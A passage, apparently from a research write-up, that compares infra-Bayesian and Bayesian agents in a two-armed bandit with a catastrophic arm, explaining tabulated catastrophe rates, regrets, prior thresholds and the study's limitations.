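| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

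In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did much better than the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than the one with the right prior. Exploring by Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, did little to correct the wrong prior, and Bayesian agents that used it still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

The regrets in the table are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then lowers expected reward by 9.6 compared with the other arm, so a median regret of 9.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm lowers expected reward by 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It had little chance to learn that the world was safe because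 it avoided the arm that could have provided the evidence.

If the probability of a risky world is a, the better-paying arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10a, which falls below 0.3 once a exceeds 0.04. For the Bayesian agent to prefer that arm at the start, its prior therefore had to be wrong enough to give the risky world a probability of no more than 4%. A Bayesian agent that gave it 5% would have started out just as cautious, and one that started from even odds would have lost about as much reward in safe worlds. Over many worlds, the caution increases average reward only if more than about 4% of them are risky.

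Minimizing worst-case regret would lead to nearly the same policy in this bandit as maximizing worst-case value, although the two criteria led to very different training in the mazes. Compared with an agent that knows which arm pays more, an agent that always avoids the uncertain arm earns at most 40 less over 100 pulls, while one that always pulls it can earn 960 less. Pulling it with probability 0.04 lowers the worst-case regret only slightly, to 38.4.

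Both bandit problems are tiny and have no states, so the agent's choices never change the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only finitely many outcomes and a few hypotheses. They also note that the agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. They measure regret against the best policy for the true world, which is a stricter standard than the worst-case benchmark used in the √T bounds for robust bandits.
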